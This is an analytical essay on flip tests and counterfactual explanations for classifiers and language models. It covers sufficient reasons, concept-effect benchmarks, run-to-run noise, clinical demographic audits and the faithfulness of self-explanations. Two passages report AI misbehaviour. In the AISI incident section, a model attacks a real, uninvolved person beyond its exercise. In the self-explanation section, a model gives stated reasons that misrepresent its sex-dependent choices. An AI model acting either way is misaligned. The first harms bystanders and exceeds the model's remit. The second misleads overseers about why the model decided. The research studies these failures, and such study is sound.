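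Necessary reasons can fail to exist because every possible change to the values has to alter the decision. The refused loan applicant has none, since one extra unit of income, savings or both leaves the refusal in place. Such cases will be common with numerical features. Sceptical sufficient reasons can also fail to exist. With XOR at (0, 0), changing x₁ to 1 alters the output only if x₂ stays at 0, and changing both inputs doesn't alter it.

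A credulous sufficient reason always exists, because a classifier gives at least two different outputs. We can take any case with a different output, and the values that differ from ours form a flip. The complete description of that other case is a global sufficient reason. But there can be many sufficient reasons. For a climber on a hot day, the outing program has one global necessary reason for the beach and eight global sufficient reasons against it. The paper concludes that necessary reasons suit people better when they exist, since one short statement covers every alternative value.

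Most of these explanations are hard to compute. If the model is a known logical formula with yes-or-no features, checking a proposed flip is easy because it takes one run of the model. Checking that a reason holds for all cases, or that a flip is the nearest one, is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every model. Finding an explanation is also hard for every type except sceptical sufficient reasons, and those are hard to find too when features have more than two values. Kelly and Chockler prove similar results for images, which is why their tool only approximates the smallest sets.

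### When sufficient sets are too large

The refused applicant's only sufficient set is the entire form, an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. Telling them that these two values together guarantee a refusal is correct but adds little to what they already know. In models that combine many weak features, sufficient sets will often be long. Watson and colleagues note that people struggle to keep more than seven things in mind, and that philosophers and social scientists overwhelmingly prefer explanations with fewer causes.

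They recommend combining features into larger units that people understand. In a test on spam, they divided each email into about ten parts, such as the sender, subject line and first sentence, instead of thousands of words. If the features can't be combined this way, they doubt that explaining a finished model will help much.

An analyst can also shorten a sufficient set by weakening the guarantee, either by accepting some exceptions, as an anchor does, or by restricting the contexts. For example, among applicants who earn no more than 100,000, savings of 25,000 are enough to guarantee a refusal. This explanation is shorter and more informative than the full set, as long as the lender states the income limit. But the contexts can be too narrow. In the ladybug example, a set that is sufficient on a black background can fail once a few more pixels appear.

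The objection is therefore convincing against giving every applicant a complete sufficient set. It is weaker when someone already has a particular set in mind. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender treats a past default as enough for refusal can test this without listing every sufficient set, by entering a default on many otherwise strong applications. A single approval would show that a default alone doesn't guarantee refusal. If the lender refuses them all, the auditor has good evidence that a default is enough, but not proof unless the test covered every combination of the other entries.

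## Flip tests on language models

An auditor can add a past default to an application form by changing one field, but an application letter given to a language model has no such field. The model receives the letter as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Replacing one token is a well-defined intervention, but people rarely want to know whether a particular token caused a refusal. They ask about concepts, such as the applicant's sex or past debts, and many parts of a text can express the same concept.

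Changing one concept usually changes others. For example, a medical note might describe a 25-year-old woman whose only medication is an oral contraceptive. If an editor changes only "woman" to "man", the note contradicts itself, and the model gets an input unlike anything in real records. If the editor also deletes the contraceptive, the note loses a medically relevant fact, because some of these pills raise the risk of blood clots. Neither edit changes only the patient's sex.

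Language models normally draw each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a yes on one run and a no on the next. A difference between two runs therefore doesn't show that editing the prompt had an effect.

### The effect of a concept on an output

The usual definition comes from research on images. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

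E_g[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

Here C is 1 if the concept is present, and g is the process that turns concepts into an image. The formula is the average causal effect of a two-valued feature, except that the concept reaches the classifier only through g. The effect therefore depends on g as well as on f. For example, the same classifier may respond differently to a car pasted into a photograph of a street and a car that was there when the photograph was taken.

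To show why correlations aren't enough, Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical bars were green. Recolouring a bar didn't change the network's prediction, so the effect of colour was 0. But TCAV, a method for finding concepts in a network's internal activity, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

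They had drawn the bars themselves, so they could recolour them exactly. For photographs, they trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. They warn that such a model can pick up the correlations it is supposed to remove, for instance by adding cars when asked for bicycles. The definition also assumes that one concept can be set without changing the others, which is impossible for concepts that exclude each other.

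For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews so that the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise became positive, became negative or disappeared. They were supposed to keep everything else the same. This gave 15,089 texts, and five people labelled each one. For 99 percent of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect now had the intended value.

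The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to predict a review's overall rating. The effect of a concept on one review is the model's output for one version of the review minus its output for another. The table shows the average effects, in stars, of changing an aspect from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Effect on people's ratings | Effect on the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
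| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The order is the same in both columns, and Abraham and colleagues consider them well aligned. But the model responded about 45 percent more strongly to service than people did, which an ordinary accuracy score would not show.

They treated these measured effects as the correct answers and tested several methods that estimate concept effects without edited texts. Most did no better than a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired opinions and takes the difference between the model's outputs on the two reviews.

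Human edits have their own faults. Many of the crowdworkers' rewrites changed a large part of the text. The labels can show that the opinion of the service stayed the same when somebody rewrote the part about food, but they don't cover tone, length or any other unlabelled feature. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) add in *LIBERTy* that a person's guess at how a review would have read is only an approximation of the true counterfactual.

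They instead write the causal model first. Its equations determine the concepts, and a language model turns the concepts into a text, using a fixed template and an invented author. To change a concept, the researchers set its value, recalculate the concepts that depend on it and have the language model rewrite the text with the same template and author. This gives the concept's total effect, whereas the restaurant edits aimed at a direct effect. The counterfactuals are exact, but only for an artificial world whose causal equations the researchers chose.

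Toker and colleagues built three datasets this way, on diagnosing diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence. Models trained on the data reproduced the effects that the equations specified. Some general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, responded very little to demographic concepts, possibly because their developers had trained them not to.

### Answers that vary from run to run

Suppose a model answers yes with probability 0.6 both before and after an edit. The edit has no effect, but if we take one answer from each version, they differ with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Someone who counts flips would report that the edit changed almost half of the answers.

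Suppose a different edit lowers the probability of a yes from 0.95 to 0.55. This is a large effect, but one answer sampled before the edit and one sampled after it differ with probability 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.455, which is slightly less often than in the previous example, where the edit had no effect.

| Probability of yes before | After | Single answers differ | Most likely answer changes |
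|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 48% | no |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 45.5% | no |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 50% | yes |

The last column shows the results with the model's temperature set to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely token. This removes the noise, but it also hides the large effect in the second row while still showing the tiny one in the third.

The earlier solution for programs that use random numbers was to run both versions with the same random numbers. The model can draw a number between 0 and 1 and answer yes if the number is below the probability of a yes. When both versions use the same draw, the first edit never flips the answer. The second edit flips it whenever the draw falls between 0.55 and 0.95, which happens 40 percent of the time and matches the change in probability.

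*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to changes in the model itself. The method infers which random draws could have produced a given text, then generates the text the altered model would have produced from the same draws. This makes it meaningful to ask what would have happened to one particular answer. The result still depends on how the program turns random numbers into words, because two procedures with identical probabilities can produce different individual flips. People who use a commercial model over the internet usually can't control the draws.

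*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a permutation test for whether editing a prompt changes the distribution of a model's answers. The analyst runs the original and altered prompts many times, collecting the same number of answers from each, then pools the answers and repeatedly divides the pool into two random groups. If the random groups rarely differ as much as the answers to the two prompts do, the edit probably changed the distribution.

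For example, 20 runs of each version might give 19 yeses before the edit and 11 after it. Splitting these 40 answers at random into two groups of 20 would produce a gap this large less than 1 percent of the time. Twenty runs are therefore enough to detect an effect of this size, but smaller effects require many more. Finding no difference doesn't show that the two distributions are the same. For longer answers, the test compares texts with a similarity score, so it can't detect differences that don't affect the score.

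### Control edits

An edit can change the probabilities for reasons unrelated to the concept. Adding a sentence about a patient's race also makes the prompt longer and moves the other sentences further down. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore compares the effect of editing a medical case with two baselines. The weaker baseline is how much the answers change when the unchanged prompt is run again. The stricter one is how much they change after a harmless rewording of similar size.

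The paper applied the weaker comparison to 24 combinations of edit, triage task and model. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers significantly more than repetition alone. In the other ten, some answers flipped, but all of those flips could have been noise.

Rewording matters because a model can be sensitive to phrasing in general. Suppose it recommends a hospital visit with probability 0.70 for the original note, 0.60 after a change to the patient's sex, and 0.61 after a rewording that leaves the sex alone. The drop of 0.10 may be real and still provide almost no evidence that the model responds to sex, since rewording alone produces a drop of 0.09.

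So besides the count of flips, a sound report gives the number of runs for each version, the change in the probability of each answer, and the changes that control edits of similar size produced. It should also include the edited texts, since they determine which intervention took place.

### An audit of clinical answers

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) tested six language models on 150 US medical licensing questions. They put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before each question, using two sexes and three racial or ethnic groups, and compared each answer with the model's answer to the original question. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3 percent).

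Random variation could account for all of the changes seen in one clinical answer in five when demographic details were edited, so the design doesn't show that those details caused the changes. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so their answers to the same question could vary. If a model gives one answer 88.5 percent of the time and another answer otherwise, two runs of the same question differ 2 × 0.885 × 0.115 = 20.4 percent of the time. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues had ten runs of each question and could have compared them to measure how much the answers varied without any edit, but they don't report doing so.

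They also had no control phrase, and the demographic phrase often changed more than demographics. The program set the age to 45 unless it recognised an age at the start of the question, so one altered question describes a 45-year-old white man who "presents with a 25-year-old woman". The model changed its answer to that question, perhaps because the question no longer made sense. The researchers call the procedure a stress test and say that it doesn't isolate the effects of race or sex. They also say that a changed answer isn't necessarily unfair, since sex can be relevant to a diagnosis.

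The rates for individual models are harder still to interpret. They range from 16.0 to 59.3 percent and average 36 percent, but the overall rate is 20.3 percent. The average and the overall rate should match because every model had the same number of comparisons, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ. The audit shows that these models often give unstable answers to slightly altered questions, but not how much of the instability comes from race or sex.

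### An edit with no measured effect

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a follow-up to a security exercise in which Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked a real person who wasn't part of the exercise. In the full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation with simulated tools. They put up to 16 statements in the model's notes indicating that the target was a real, uninvolved person. The rate of attacks didn't fall, and with all 16 statements the model attacked in every run.

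The same statements did change the model's answers to direct questions. After about four statements, it answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. An input feature can therefore clearly change a model's answers about an action with no measured effect on whether the model takes that action.

Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 in 25 runs, so the model's behaviour depended on its notes. However, the attack rate was already at its maximum before the edits. Statements that only slightly weakened a very strong tendency to attack would not have changed the rate, so the result rules out a large effect but not a small one.

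### Flip tests of stated reasons

If a model's answers about its behaviour can differ from what it does, the reasons it gives for a decision may be wrong too. Researchers often check these reasons with a flip test, in which they insert a fact into the input and see whether the answer changes. If it does and the model's explanation doesn't mention the fact, they call the explanation unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the answer came about.

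Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan. Someone then adds to the letter that the applicant sings in a church choir, and the model recommends approval "because the applicant has a steady income". The income was just as steady before, so the explanation seems to leave out what changed the recommendation.

This conclusion assumes that the choir caused the change. If the model would approve this applicant 60 percent of the time with or without the choir, the two answers will differ in almost half of such tests. An explanation that correctly omits the choir will then count as unfaithful. The same error occurs if adding any other sentence would have had the same effect.

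The test also assumes that a faithful explanation has to mention everything that made a difference. If the choir moved the probability of approval from 0.49 to 0.51, the model's most likely answer changes, but income and debts may still account for nearly all of the decision. People also leave out such minor influences when they explain their own decisions. The inserted fact may also affect the decision indirectly. If the letter says that the applicant has retired, the model may infer a low income and correctly give that as its reason without mentioning the retirement.

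An explanation can pass the test by repeating every fact in the letter, so passing proves little. A true explanation can fail the reverse test, which removes a fact that the explanation cites, if another fact was also enough for the answer. Omitting a fact is good evidence against an explanation when changing that fact has a large effect, control edits don't reproduce the effect, and the explanation either claims to be complete or denies that the fact mattered.

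In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two faithfulness tests to select a model's most faithful explanations and found that the two selections could differ substantially.

### Whether explanations help predict other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, criticise tests that insert random words, because the resulting texts are often irrelevant or unnatural. They propose instead that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions.

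They took real records from seven datasets, such as descriptions of heart patients and employees, and paired each with another record that differed in at most two features. A model answered a question about the first record and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for the second record, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

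(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, if accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the explanation provides 9 of the 30 missing points, a gain of 30 percent.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of records, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Larger models did better within one family of open models, but commercial models showed no clear trend.

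Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the result may have a simpler cause. A model that gives a lot of weight to age will tend to mention age in its explanations and rely on it in its next answer, without having examined its own workings. Either way, a model's own explanation contains information about it that another model's explanation lacks.

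Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. It spared the women both times, although its stated principle implied continuing straight both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar on the same question.

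The wider data don't show a general pattern of models concealing social bias, although such cases suggest one. When models predicted people's income, highly misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely if education was changed, while changing sex or race made no difference.

Each model answered each question only once. If a model would answer yes to the second question 60 percent of the time, even the best predictor will be wrong in 40 percent of runs. Some of the explanations that seem misleading may therefore accurately describe a model whose answers vary.

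Explanations can also raise the share of correct predictions just by making a predictor guess more often. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports results for a language model that could decline to guess. In one condition, explanations raised its share of correct predictions from 48 to 71 percent, but they also raised the share of cases in which it guessed from 62 to 94 percent. When it did guess, it was right 77 percent of the time without explanations and 76 percent with them. The test by Mayne and colleagues avoids this problem because their predictors always had to answer.

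### Models that write their own flips

Another way to test a model's explanation of its own answers is to ask it for a counterfactual. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify a text, edit it as little as possible so that their own answer would change, and then classify the edited version. The models ranged from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and the tasks were classifying film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

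Larger models had a much higher share of successful flips, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and share. Each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points, or roughly 70 points over the approximately six doublings from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The trend can't continue much further, since the share can't exceed 100 percent.

The larger models also more often edited words that people had marked as evidence for the answer. Asking a model to identify the important words first increased this overlap and kept the edits smaller, which made the explanations look better to people. But the flips succeeded less often, so the explanations described the model's behaviour less well.

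As with any flip, success doesn't show that every edited word mattered. It also doesn't show self-knowledge, because any competent writer can make a positive film review negative, and nearly every classifier will then change its answer. To test for self-knowledge, researchers would have to check whether a model's own edits flip its answers more reliably than another model's edits do, especially when the two models disagree.

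Deb Purkayastha and colleagues gave their six medical models a harder version of this task. The models had to make a small, plausible change to a case so that a specified different answer became correct. In one successful example, the original question was about the dose of a blood thinner for a patient weighing 50 kilograms. The model changed the weight to 100 kilograms, which raised the correct dose from 1,500 units to the target answer of 3,000.

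Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. In more than half of the failures, the change was plausible but the model didn't give the target answer. Model size predicted success poorly. MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 63 percent of attempts, while a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek succeeded in 10 percent, although it answered 82 percent of the original questions correctly. Kalyvas and colleagues compared sizes only within families of similar models, so their result is compatible with this one. Language models judged which medical changes were plausible, and no clinician checked those judgments.

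### Changing the reasoning instead of the input

All of these tests change the input. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) instead changes the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The test inserts a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of the reasoning and lets the model continue from there. The model passes if its reasoning is consistent with its answer both with and without the insertion, and if the insertion changes the reasoning or the answer.

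Across 12 open models and 7,186 problems, 49.7 percent of the outputs failed. Most failures were inconsistencies, such as when the reasoning supported one answer but the model gave another without explaining why. Failures were most common in mathematics and programming.

The test checks whether the written reasoning influences the answer, which a change to the input can't show directly. A model can fail even if its reasoning does influence its answer, because it may notice the planted error, correct it and return to its original answer. Passing doesn't show that the written reasoning is complete. In the loan example, the model's answer could depend on its written remarks about income, while the choir determined whether it wrote them.
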